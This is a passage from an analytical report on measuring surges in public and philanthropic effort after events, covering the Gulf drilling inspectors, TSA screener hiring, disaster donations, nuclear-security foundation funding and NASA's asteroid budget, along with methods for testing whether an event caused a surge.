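Workload does not explain why the number of inspectors rose when it did. The Gulf had 65 producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet in 1985 and 602 in 2009, yet the number of inspectors had barely changed. The spill seems to have prompted the government to respond to a workload that had been growing for 25 years. Even then, the number of inspectors rose to only 92, about 1.5 times the earlier number, and so did not keep pace with deepwater wells. However, most Gulf facilities were in shallower water, so the growth in deepwater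 wells overstates the growth in total inspection work.

New duties also took up some of the added capacity. Inspectors now had to watch tests of blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, before drilling could begin. Even so, GAO estimated that 14 additional inspectors allowed BSEE to visit all or nearly all production facilities in the Gulf in fiscal 2012. With 28, it could also have made extra visits to some, but not all, high-risk facilities.

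### Homeland security after 2001

The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 with about 180,000 staff, but most of them already worked for the government. The department combined 22 existing agencies and offices, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the customs and immigration services. Counting all 180,000 as a response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, would mostly count relabelled staff as new effort.

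To avoid this, an analyst can use the combined staff of the older agencies before the merger as the baseline. Tracking each occupation separately also helps, because growth in one can hide cuts in another. Even then, the counts will not show that Coast Guard crews spent more time protecting ports after the attacks.

Airport screeners were the largest group of new federal employees. Before the attacks, airlines paid private companies that employed roughly 16,000 screeners. In November 2001, Congress required the government to take over screening within a year. The new Transportation Security Administration had about 55,000 screeners by early 2003.

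If the baseline includes only federal employees, it is zero and the peak ratio is undefined. Including the private screeners gives a ratio of about 3.4 and an increase of roughly 39,000 people, or just over a fifth of the new department's staff. Hiring began within months of the attacks, and the number of screeners peaked about a year and a half after them.

TSA then cut about 6,000 screening jobs in 2003, and Congress limited it to 45,000 full-time-equivalent screeners for fiscal 2004. Relative to the private workforce, this implies that about three quarters of the increase remained a year after the peak. The estimate is rough because the peak is a headcount and the limit is in full-time equivalents. If some screeners worked part-time, the decline looks larger than it was.

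Part of the growth came because Congress also required TSA to screen all checked luggage, which airlines had mostly not done before. The attacks led to that requirement, so the additional workload counts as part of the response.

The case also shows that governments can hire very quickly if they accept some risk. TSA put many screeners to work before finishing their background checks, and dismissed more than a thousand of them after the checks.

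Border Patrol staffing grew only 10 percent between 2001 and 2004, from about 9,800 agents to 10,800. It then rose to about 12,300 in 2006, 17,500 in 2008 and 21,400 in 2011. Most of this growth followed President Bush's decision in 2006 to add 6,000 agents in response to illegal immigration. Attributing the whole increase to the 2001 attacks would give a misleading peak lag of ten years and a misleading peak ratio of 2.2.

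### Why an agency can survive without its capacity

Political scientists have studied how long government agencies last, which might be a simple measure of persistence. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, examined 175 organisations that were part of the US federal government in 1923 and found that 148 of them (85 percent) still existed in 1973.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) estimated that 62 percent of the federal agencies founded after 1946 had ended by 1997, often after a change in political control. One reason his result differs so much from Kaufman's is that Kaufman compared two dates, so he missed any agency that began and ended between them. Kaufman also counted an organisation as surviving after a change of name or department, while Lewis used a stricter definition.

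In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that an agency's risk of termination rises until roughly five years after its founding, then declines. An agency set up after a disaster may therefore be most vulnerable a few years later, when public attention has probably faded. But if it survives this period, it has a good chance of lasting much longer.

An agency can also end while its work continues. The Interior Department abolished the Minerals Management Service, which had regulated offshore drilling before the spill, and divided its work among three successors. A strict count of agencies would treat the abolition as a death, even though the number of Gulf inspectors was rising.

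The NRC is an example of the opposite. It has existed continuously since 1975, but in 1998 its chairman told senators that its research budget had fallen by about 80 percent over 17 years. Most of that money had gone to outside researchers, so tracking the agency's survival or counting its staff would not have detected the loss.

Founding a new agency does not guarantee new abilities either. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE still relied on pre-spill procedures for investigating accidents. In 2011, the Interior Department announced the opening of a national training centre for inspectors and engineers. Two years later, BSEE decided to rely on existing staff and contractors rather than build or acquire a facility for it, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016). By July 2016, the bureau had six full-time training staff and still had no certification programme for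 inspectors, although two oversight bodies had recommended one in 2010.

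## Tracking philanthropic giving

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Disaster giving goes mostly to immediate relief* reports that people often donate within days of a disaster, but that little of what the public gives pays for prevention. Foundations pay for much of the private work on reducing hazards, and they plan their grants over years. Tracking both therefore requires separate series, a daily or weekly one for public donations and a yearly one for foundation grants.

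### How long disaster donations last

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses records of 4.5 million gifts that about 108,000 people in Britain made to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. The records cover gifts made from special accounts for charitable donations and include the exact dates. During this period, the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which raises money jointly for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

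For each day t, the researchers fitted this equation:

log(sₜ) = a + Σ βₙWₙ + νₜ + uₜ

Here sₜ is the total given to DEC and its members, and a is a constant. Wₙ equals 1 in the nth week after an appeal and 0 otherwise. νₜ allows for the long-term trend, the time of year, holidays and similar patterns, and uₜ is the unexplained remainder. Each βₙ corresponds to a fractional change from the baseline of e^βₙ − 1 in that week.

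In the first five weeks after an appeal, donations to DEC and its members were 381 percent above the baseline. They were 54 percent above it in the next five weeks and 12 percent in the five after that. In the last five weeks the difference was 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. These figures imply a half-life of about two weeks and a plateau share of roughly zero.

Donations did not rise significantly in the two weeks before an appeal or on the date of the disaster. The launch of the appeal is therefore a better start date than the disaster for measuring a surge, and donations probably start to rise within days of the launch.

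Yearly data would hide nearly all of this. Donations averaged about 113 percent above the baseline over the 20 weeks, which would raise a yearly total by roughly 43 percent. Scharf and colleagues give a lower 20-week average of 71 percent because they average logarithms, which reduces the influence of the initial spike.

Just over half of the account holders were among the top tenth of British donors. These donors provide a large share of all donations, but the results may not apply to someone who gives once after watching the news.

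Fundraising can also produce a surge without a disaster. Two annual British telethons increased donations to their own charities for about six weeks, even though they publicise continuing needs rather than new ones.

In *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, Brown and Minty (2006) used daily US data on online donations to eight relief agencies over 100 days. Donations peaked on December 31, five days after the Indian Ocean tsunami and one day after news coverage peaked. December 31 was also the usual deadline for tax deductions, which may partly explain the timing. Congress extended the deadline for tsunami gifts to January 31, and donations jumped again on that day, by about 220 percent of the daily average.

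Brown and Minty estimated that each additional minute of tsunami coverage on the main evening news programmes raised that day's donations by about 13 percent of the average, and that a 700-word newspaper story raised them by about 18 percent. Because donations might also influence news coverage, they made a second estimate using changes in tsunami coverage caused by competing news about the Iraq war. The estimate for television hardly changed. Researchers have used competing news in a similar way to study government relief.

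Donations declined over time even when the amount of coverage was the same. The estimated drop between the ninth and tenth days was 13.5 percent of an average day's donations, but only 2.9 percent between the 49th and 50th. Donors keep giving for longer after some disasters. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the total raised almost doubled between the second month and the sixth.

Totals for different appeals may also cover different gifts. DEC reports that its tsunami appeal raised £392 million in two months, but unlike its other totals, this one leaves out gifts people made directly to its member charities. Comparing this total with those of later appeals would understate the response to the tsunami.

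### Whether disaster gifts replace other gifts

A surge in donations to disaster relief is partly a transfer if donors give less to other causes. In the British data, gifts to all other charities rose by 10 percent in the first five weeks after an appeal, then fell below the baseline. Over the full 20 weeks, gifts to these charities were unchanged and total giving was almost 7 percent higher. Donors seem to have made some of their other gifts earlier than planned, so an analyst who stopped after five weeks would have overestimated the growth in giving. Donations to health charities, however, were about 5 percent below the baseline over the 20 weeks.

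*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) uses American tax records to measure giving after 327 tornadoes that each killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. It looks at donors who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, because people closer by might have lost income or given goods instead of money. Together, these donors gave about $2.2 million more per death. Donations to charities in the donors' own areas did not fall.

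The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to more than $4 million. The tax records cover only the about 30 percent of households that itemised their deductions, although these households made about 84 percent of individual donations. The records are yearly, so they can show whether total giving rose but not how many weeks the rise took or lasted.

Other research has found that giving after a disaster can displace other donations. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues report in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while political donations fell by 18.8 percent. Brown and Wong found in *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?* that gifts for China's 2008 earthquake appeared to compete with gifts for the cyclone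 that had struck Myanmar ten days earlier. Total charitable giving can therefore rise while some causes receive less.

None of these studies covers foundations. A foundation usually sets its budget in advance as a share of its assets, so money for a new priority is more likely to come from an old one.

### Foundation grants for nuclear security

Foundations pay for research, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The table combines an estimate by the consultancy Redstone, given in GiveWell's *Nuclear security*, with yearly figures from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a grant database. The yearly figures appear in a 2022 prediction-market question, Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*.

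| Year | Philanthropic funding |
|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | $31m a year |
| 2016 | $45.9m |
| 2017 | $72.9m |
| 2018 | $83.7m |
| 2019 | $49.8m |
| 2020 | $33.5m |
| 2021 | $27.2m |

With 2010–2012 as the baseline, the peak ratio is 2.7. One year after the peak, 36 percent of the excess remained, and after two years 5 percent did. In inflation-adjusted terms, none of the excess remained by 2020. With 2016 as the baseline, the peak ratio is 1.8, and 10 percent of the excess remained after one year.

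These figures are rough because Redstone and the database may have counted different grants. The 2021 figure is also probably too low, since the database may not yet have included all of that year's grants. Above all, no single event clearly started the surge, so we can't measure an onset lag or peak lag from the series. North Korea's nuclear and missile tests in 2017 might explain part of the rise, but funding was already increasing, and one of the largest funders had changed its strategy two years earlier.

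### Dependence on one funder

The MacArthur Foundation began supporting nuclear security work in the 1980s. GiveWell estimated its nuclear budget at about $10 million in 2014, about the same as the Carnegie Corporation of New York's. In 2015, MacArthur made nuclear security one of its "big bets", aiming to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate stockpiles by 2025. It then spent about $20 million a year, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

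*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts MacArthur's average giving at about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020. MacArthur's grants since 2014 came to $104 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, which is about $15 million a year over seven years but $21 million over five. The two averages may differ mainly in when they start.

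In 2021, MacArthur announced that it would leave the nuclear field after giving a final $30 million over three years. Its board had concluded that it no longer had a clear path to its 2025 goal, despite significant evidence that grantees had influenced nuclear policy. MacArthur had raised its funding because it adopted an ambitious goal, and it withdrew because it no longer expected to reach that goal, so neither change was a response to a nuclear incident.

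Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and its nuclear threats made the hazard more salient, but MacArthur still planned to end its grants in 2023. A fall in funding after an event can therefore result from a decision that a funder had already made. Other funders may still have given more because of the invasion.

But MacArthur's decisions cannot explain the whole surge. Total funding rose by $38 million between 2016 and 2018, more than twice what MacArthur granted in an average year. Either MacArthur dated an unusually large share of its awards to those years, or other funders also gave more.

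MacArthur provided about a third of the field's average funding of $47 million a year. A simple check on any grant series is to remove the largest funder and see whether the surge remains. Removing MacArthur would leave an average of $32 million a year, almost exactly the 2010–2012 level before adjusting for inflation.

Single grantees can be even more dependent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which compiled the biodefense budgets discussed earlier, lost its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year, according to its director, John Tierney. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that MacArthur later closed other programmes too, but that nuclear grantees had the greatest difficulty because so few other funders support them. Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". If experienced people leave, restoring the budget a few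 years later will not immediately restore capacity.

### What replaced the money

Toma expected the gap after 2023 to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, had put the gap at over $7 million. Both estimates assumed that other funders would stay. In 2022, six forecasters on Metaculus' *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022) gave a median of $17.6 million for total funding in 2025, and the middle 50% of their forecast ran from about $7 million to $39 million. The median is far below the $42 million that Toma's figures imply.

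In 2025, the Carnegie Corporation announced a joint fund with Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. The fund received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. It held a second call for proposals in May 2026, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

The fund's first round came to about a third of what MacArthur had been giving each year. The fund's members also make their own grants, so this comparison understates how much of MacArthur's funding was replaced. Applicants had submitted more than $68 million in promising proposals, so at least in 2025, many more people were willing to work in the field than the fund could pay. Some applicants may have been newcomers, so this does not show that the field had kept its experienced staff.

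Carnegie has awarded more than $160 million over four decades, which makes it the largest remaining philanthropic funder in the field. Its next change in strategy could therefore have as large an effect as MacArthur's.

### Climate grants and the size of a pledge

Climate philanthropy has grown more steadily. Foundation grants for limiting climate change roughly tripled between 2015 and 2021, according to the ClimateWorks Foundation. With 2015 as the baseline, the peak ratio is at least about 3, similar to the ratio for nuclear security. But giving did not decline in this period, so retention and half-life cannot be calculated.

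One donor again had a large influence. In February 2020, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, pledged $10 billion for work on climate change, which his fund plans to spend by 2030. He announced the first grants, $791 million for 16 organisations, that November. The 2020 total would therefore be more than ten times larger in a data series based on pledges than in one based on awards. If spread evenly over the decade, payments would be about $1 billion a year.

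The date of one very rich person's pledge is weak evidence of how quickly donors in general respond to events. This is true even though an analyst could try to link the pledge to the Australian bushfires of that season, or to Amazon employees who had been demanding action on climate change.

### Problems in grant data

A foundation's awards can vary widely even when its plans are stable. MacArthur's total awards for all causes rose from $199 million in 2020 to $456 million in 2021, then fell to $175 million in 2022, according to Devex's *Who are the MacArthur Foundation's top grantees?*. A cause that received a constant share of these awards would appear to surge and collapse within two years.

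Payments for a single hazard are harder to find than awards. MacArthur Foundation's *Financials* gives $352.9 million in payments for 2024, whereas Devex's figures imply about $260 million in new awards. The payments are higher partly because they include investments as well as grants. An analyst who has only awards can spread them over several years, as with the coronavirus vaccine grants.

*Regranting*, in which a foundation gives money to a fund that passes it on to other organisations, causes a different error. Suppose a foundation gives a fund $6 million in year 1, and the fund grants $2 million to research groups that year and the other $4 million in year 2. A database that includes both the foundation's grant and the fund's grants counts the same $6 million twice.

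| Method of counting | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's grant | $6m | $0 | $6m |
| Grants to research groups | $2m | $4m | $6m |
| All grants in the database | $8m | $4m | $12m |

The database total is twice the real amount, and retention after a year is 50 percent against a baseline of zero. Counting only the foundation's grant gives a retention of zero, and is better for measuring when donors responded. Counting only the grants to research groups puts the peak in year 2, and is better for measuring when the work could begin.

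Someone could easily count the joint nuclear fund's first round more than once. Carnegie Corporation, Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* and Longview each report the full $5.44 million, so adding up their figures would give more than $16 million. Even a single foundation's records can contain regranted money. The recipients in MacArthur Foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* include the Ploughshares Fund, which makes its own grants for nuclear security.

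*Donor-advised funds*, accounts from which people recommend gifts to charities, make dates and donors harder to identify. In the United States, donors get a tax deduction when they pay money in, but there is no deadline for the money to reach a working charity. A donor might respond to an earthquake within a week, and the charity might receive the money two years later, often without learning who gave it. The British study avoided the problem with dates by counting gifts from the accounts to charities rather than deposits.

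Tax filings also take a long time to appear. An American foundation whose financial year ends in December can extend its filing deadline to the following November, so a grant from January 2025 may not become public for 22 months. A sudden drop in the last year or two of a series is often just missing data. Charities' financial years start in different months, so Deryugina and Marx had to match each tornado to a charity's financial year by month.

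Funders change how they describe their work. Longview's nuclear programme, for example, now gives particular attention to the effects of AI on nuclear weapons. One database might count a grant for this work as nuclear security, and another as AI safety. Anyone comparing the two fields should choose a rule for these grants before adding them up, such as splitting each one equally between the fields.

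## Testing whether the event caused the surge

The meteor that exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on February 15, 2013 probably did not cause the doubling of NASA's budget for finding dangerous asteroids, from $20.5 million in fiscal 2013 to $40.5 million in fiscal 2014. The meteor was 18 metres across, and the explosion injured more than 1,000 people. But the White House had settled on the increase before the meteor arrived, according to Dreier (2019) in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. Judged by timing alone, the increase would look like a surge with a peak ratio of about 2.

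Dreier attributes the increase in funding to plans for human spaceflight instead. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but it provided no money, and the search still received less than $4 million in 2009. The budget request for fiscal 2011 came months after a review committee had proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid. The 2014 request included a mission to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. NASA cited these plans when it asked for more search money, since both required it to find suitable asteroids first.

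Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. Figures up to 2019 come from Dreier, and later ones from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) and The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
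| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 |
| 2024 | – | 296.7 |
| 2026 | 304.2 | at least 300.0 |

For fiscal 2011, the White House requested $20.8 million but NASA received $7.8 million, probably because Congress mostly extended the previous year's funding. The first large jump therefore comes in 2011 in the requests but in 2012 in the money received. If a meteor had exploded in early 2011, an analyst who saw only the money received might have thought the explosion caused an increase that the White House had proposed a year earlier.

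Most of the later growth paid for spacecraft. In 2017 and 2018, Congress added money for DART, a mission to deflect an asteroid. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory that managed the mission needed work. In 2024, $255.7 million went to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids. The remaining $41.0 million of that year's budget was almost the same as the whole budget in 2014, and worth about a quarter less after inflation. According to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), one full-time civil servant oversaw the work in 2014, and still only one did in May 2025.

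In its 2026 request, NASA projected that the budget would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028. The entire drop comes from NEO Surveyor, which NASA will have finished building by then, so the drop would not be evidence of fading interest. The rest of the budget would rise slightly, from $40.8 million to $44.0 million.

Extending the series has become harder. Dreier (2026) reports in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* that the request omitted NASA's spending in earlier years. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) adds that NASA had not released its 2026 spending plan by April 20. For 2027, a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists. But The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub* reports that the White House has since asked for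 temporary funding through March 31, 2027.

### Checking when officials made the decision

The simplest causal test is to find the earliest document that contains the new amount and compare its date with the date of the event. If officials chose the amount before an event that nobody could foresee, the event did not cause their choice. The test assumes that nobody changed the amount afterwards, which earlier drafts of the budget could check. This matters for Chelyabinsk because the White House published its 2014 request in April 2013, about eight weeks after the explosion. The argument therefore depends on Dreier being right that the figure was final before the explosion.

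Congress had granted the 2012 and 2013 requests in full, so its approval of the 2014 request was not unusual. The explosion might still have helped, since Congress had cut the 2011 request by more than 60 percent. The first request that officials prepared after the explosion, for fiscal 2015, was slightly lower than the one before. The next, for 2016, was $10 million higher. If Chelyabinsk raised spending at all, that smaller increase is a more plausible effect than the doubling in 2014.

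Dates can also help compare rival explanations. The NASA Office of Inspector General describes the programme's growth before 2014 as a response to the 2005 law, which gave NASA a target. But funding barely changed for several years afterwards, so the law alone cannot explain the timing of the increases.

This test does not work for events that people expect. The asteroid Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. If NASA spends money in 2027 to prepare, the flyby will have caused spending that came before it.

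### Testing the series itself

Another test uses *false event dates*. The analyst measures the jump at the real date, then repeats the calculation for every other year. If the event mattered, its jump should be unusually large. For asteroid funding, there are 11 yearly changes between 2008 and 2019. The 2014 budget was 2.0 times the previous one, but the ratio was 2.6 in 2012 and 2.1 in 2019. Three of the 11 changes, including the one in 2014, were therefore at least as large as 2014's, so a randomly chosen year would have a 27 percent chance of showing a jump that large.

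This test assumes that the false dates had no important events of their own and that the series was about equally erratic throughout. If most of the large jumps fall in one part of the series, the second assumption is probably wrong. The test is also weak for short series. With 11 changes, even the largest would have a p-value of 1/11, or about 9 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

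An *interrupted time series* compares effort after the event with the earlier trend:

E(t) = a + bt + cD(t) + d(t − t₀)D(t) + u(t)

E(t) is effort in year t, and D(t) is 0 before the event date t₀ and 1 from then on. The constants a and b describe the earlier trend, c is the sudden jump, d is the change in yearly growth, and u(t) is the unexplained remainder. Because effort in one year usually resembles effort in the next, standard formulas can make the estimates of c and d look more precise than they are.

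The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the event and that nothing else changed at the same time. A departure from the trend before the event is a warning sign, and so is a change in accounting. In fiscal 2004, NASA began charging overhead costs to individual projects. The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Exploration Budget Dataset* suggests adding about 10 percent to the cost of older projects to make them comparable. Astronomers discovered Apophis in 2004, so an analyst who ignored the accounting change could mistake its effect for a response to the asteroid.

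A surge is especially hard to measure when effort was already rising, because the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the trend. A straight line through the asteroid budgets from 2008 to 2013 predicts $24 million for 2014, while constant percentage growth predicts $34 million. The actual budget was $16 million above the first prediction and $7 million above the second. For 2015 the predictions are $28 million and $51 million, so the actual $40 million was $12 million above the first and $11 million below the second. Six earlier years are too few to tell which trend is right, or even whether spending in 2015 was higher or lower than it would otherwise have been.

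### Comparing with other hazards

A similar hazard that the event did not affect can help show what would have happened anyway. Suppose spending on one hazard rises from $100 million to $180 million after an event, while spending on a similar, unaffected hazard rises from $50 million to $60 million, or 20 percent. If spending on the first hazard would also have grown by 20 percent without the event, it would have reached $120 million, so the event caused $60 million of the $80 million increase. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

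The main assumption is that effort on the two hazards would have grown at the same rate without the event. That is probably false if the growth rates already differed before the event. The comparison also fails if the event affects both hazards, as when officials moved Ebola money to Zika. Suppose $10 million of the increase in the example came from the second hazard's budget. Without that transfer, the second budget would have grown by 40 percent, to $70 million. At the same rate, the first would have reached $140 million without the event, so the true effect is only $40 million.

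Even a good comparison can't separate two causes that would both raise funding for the same hazard. Asteroid funding rose from 0.12 to 0.23 percent of NASA's budget between 2013 and 2014, so general growth at NASA does not explain the increase. But either the Chelyabinsk explosion or the plan to send astronauts to an asteroid could have raised asteroid funding without raising funding for other programs, such as Mars missions.

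If no single hazard is similar enough, an analyst can combine several unaffected hazards into a *synthetic control*, a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. The analyst chooses the weights that make the average follow the affected hazard as closely as possible before the event. The gap between the two after the event is the estimated effect.

Synthetic control assumes that the weighted average would have kept matching the hazard being studied if the event had not happened, and that the event did not affect the other hazards. A poor match before the event is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. The asteroid budget would be hard to match because it grew sixfold from 2008 to 2013, and an average can't grow faster than its fastest-growing member. The analyst can also repeat the analysis for each of the other hazards, as if the event had struck it. If several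 of them show gaps as large as the real one, the result could easily be chance.

### Competing news and disaster relief

The evidence is stronger when something unrelated to the hazard changed how salient it became. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. American television news covered about 10 percent of them, and the US government's disaster office sent relief to 19 percent.

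Disasters in the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. However, severe disasters attract both coverage and relief, and the difference fell to between 13 and 16 points after allowing for the number of people killed and affected. These counts do not fully measure severity, so Eisensee and Strömberg looked for changes in coverage that were unrelated to the disaster. They used the dates of the Olympic Games and *news pressure*, the time that evening news programmes gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster.

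When the top stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to get coverage and 3 points less likely to get relief. If other news affects relief only by displacing coverage, then coverage raises the chance of relief by about 75 points (3 divided by 4). The full calculation, which also uses the Olympics, gives 68 points, with a standard error of 25. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 points to more than 100, the largest possible effect, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

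The estimate applies only to disasters that could easily have gone either way in getting coverage. A catastrophe like the 2004 tsunami would have received relief even without coverage, and many small disasters would not have received relief even with it. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

The method would fail if busy news periods also distracted officials directly. To check this, the researchers excluded the one-third of each year's disasters that had the highest news pressure, and the effects were as large or larger. They also excluded four Olympics that had caused political disputes, and the link between the Games and relief remained just as strong. Neither news pressure nor the Olympics was related to the number of people killed or affected, which suggests that disasters in busy news periods were not milder.

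This is good evidence that salience itself can cause a government to act. But the study measured only whether the government sent any relief, not how much it spent or for how long, and it did not cover prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, so politicians have less reason to respond to news coverage with prevention.

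### Patents after floods, droughts and earthquakes

Miao and Popp (2014), in *Necessity as the Mother of Invention*, studied prevention by counting patent applications for flood control, drought-resistant crops and earthquake-resistant buildings in up to 28 countries from the mid-1980s to 2009. The damage from a disaster depends partly on how well a country has prepared, which may also be related to how much its inventors patent, so they estimated damage using rainfall and earthquake magnitudes, which governments don't control.

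Their model lets each year's patent applications depend on damage in that year and in the previous five to seven years, so it estimates the lag directly. The table shows the approximate percentage increase in patent applications from $1 billion of damage.

| Years after the disaster | Floods | Droughts | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
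| 3 | 4.7 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | −1.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 3.1 | – | – |
| 7 | −0.3 | – | – |
| Sum | 31 | 39 | 2.8 |

About half of the earthquake effect came in the year of the disaster. The response to droughts peaked three years later, and the response to floods declined unevenly over about six years. The sums combine the increases from each year, so a flood that did $1 billion of damage raised patenting by an average of about 4 percent a year over eight years. Several of the estimates for individual years are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, including those for droughts after one and five years.

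Miao and Popp also measured disasters by deaths. On that measure, the total effect of earthquakes was statistically significant only when they looked back exactly five years. Japan filed about 86 percent of the earthquake patents, so the earthquake result may depend heavily on one country. For droughts, they searched patent titles and abstracts for words such as "drought" and "resistant". If inventors mention drought more often after a bad one, part of the increase comes from changed wording. This is less likely for earthquakes, because that search used an official patent category.

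Using physical intensity assumes that an earthquake prompts inventions only through the damage it does. But a strong earthquake that does little harm might still frighten people into preparing. The estimated effect of damage would then include some of the effect of fear.

Countries without a disaster may respond too. Miao and Popp found that floods elsewhere on the same continent also raised patenting, though by much less. Li (2017) found that patenting in individual US states from 1977 to 2005 responded to disasters at the national level. Comparing states that had a flood with states that did not would therefore probably underestimate the total effect.

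### Events that come in clusters

The anthrax letters followed the September 11, 2001, attacks within weeks, so an analyst cannot tell from yearly budgets how much each contributed to the growth of biodefense. When events are this close together, it is usually better to treat them as one event and date it from the first. If they are years apart, an analyst can use a model like Miao and Popp's, in which the responses overlap and add up.

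Adding up the effects of successive events assumes that a second event has the same effect as the first. It might have less effect if people have already prepared, or more if it convinces them that the first was not a fluke. If the model repeatedly predicts too much or too little effort after second events, the assumption is wrong. Eisensee and Strömberg found no sign that the media quickly tire of disasters. Television was about 7 percent more likely to cover a disaster if it had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. They did not use this pattern to estimate how news affects relief, because the earlier disaster might also have influenced relief directly.

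### Effort that creates its own salience

People who work on a hazard often try to draw attention to it, so effort can cause salience as well as result from it. Eisensee and Strömberg mention that influential politicians spoke about the crisis in Somalia before television networks decided to cover it, even though the American intervention there in 1992 is a well-known example of television influencing foreign policy. An analyst who dated the event from the first broadcasts would have placed the cause after some of its supposed effects.

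Scientific reports raise the same difficulty. Dreier thinks a National Research Council report from early 2010 helped prepare the way for more asteroid funding. The report drew attention to the hazard, but it was also work on the hazard that someone had already decided to fund.

Searching for a hazard can also produce alarming discoveries. Astronomers found more than 26,000 of the roughly 38,000 known near-Earth asteroids and comets between September 2014 and April 2025. As telescopes improve, astronomers will report more close approaches even if the number of asteroids stays the same. Some of these reports may bring in money for more telescopes.

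This feedback makes surges larger. Suppose an event directly adds $10 million of effort, and every dollar of effort attracts another 20 cents through publicity. Those 20 cents attract 4 more, and so on, for a total of $10 million / (1 − 0.2), or $12.5 million. The event caused the whole amount. But if a campaign started the process, the campaign, not the news coverage, would have caused the $12.5 million.

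One way to reduce the problem is to study events that nobody working on the hazard could have caused, such as earthquakes and meteor explosions. For reports and campaigns, monthly data can show whether funding or staffing began to rise before coverage did. Listing the events by a fixed rule before looking at effort also helps, because people tend to remember the reports that came before large budgets.

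A rule based on news coverage has biases of its own. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires receive far more international coverage than floods and droughts. According to Eisensee and Strömberg, a drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage on American television. A list of events that made the news would therefore leave out many serious disasters, including some that might have led to a surge.

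### When a forecaster needs to know the cause

A foundation that wants to predict whether public funding will rise after an outbreak may not need a causal estimate. It can base its forecast on how often, and how quickly, funding rose after similar outbreaks. Some of those increases may have had other causes, such as a new government or a growing economy, but the forecast will still be reasonable if such causes are about as common now as they were then. The past cases must also include outbreaks that were not followed by a surge, or the forecast will be too high.

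A surge after one event is a misleading guide to the next when an important cause of the first surge is missing the second time. Asteroid funding doubled after Chelyabinsk, but the 2014 increase supported a plan to bring an asteroid within reach of astronauts. Without a similar plan, there is little reason to expect funding to double again after Apophis passes in 2029. The first regular budget request that could respond to the flyby itself would be for fiscal 2031.

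A causal estimate is also needed to decide whether to change how salient a hazard is. Suppose a charity is considering funding a campaign to get a foreign disaster onto American television. Disasters in the news receive more relief, but that alone doesn't justify the cost, because many would have received it anyway. Eisensee and Strömberg's results suggest that the campaign could make a large difference for a moderate disaster that would otherwise narrowly miss the news, but almost none for a catastrophe certain to receive help.

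## Comparing hazards in one table

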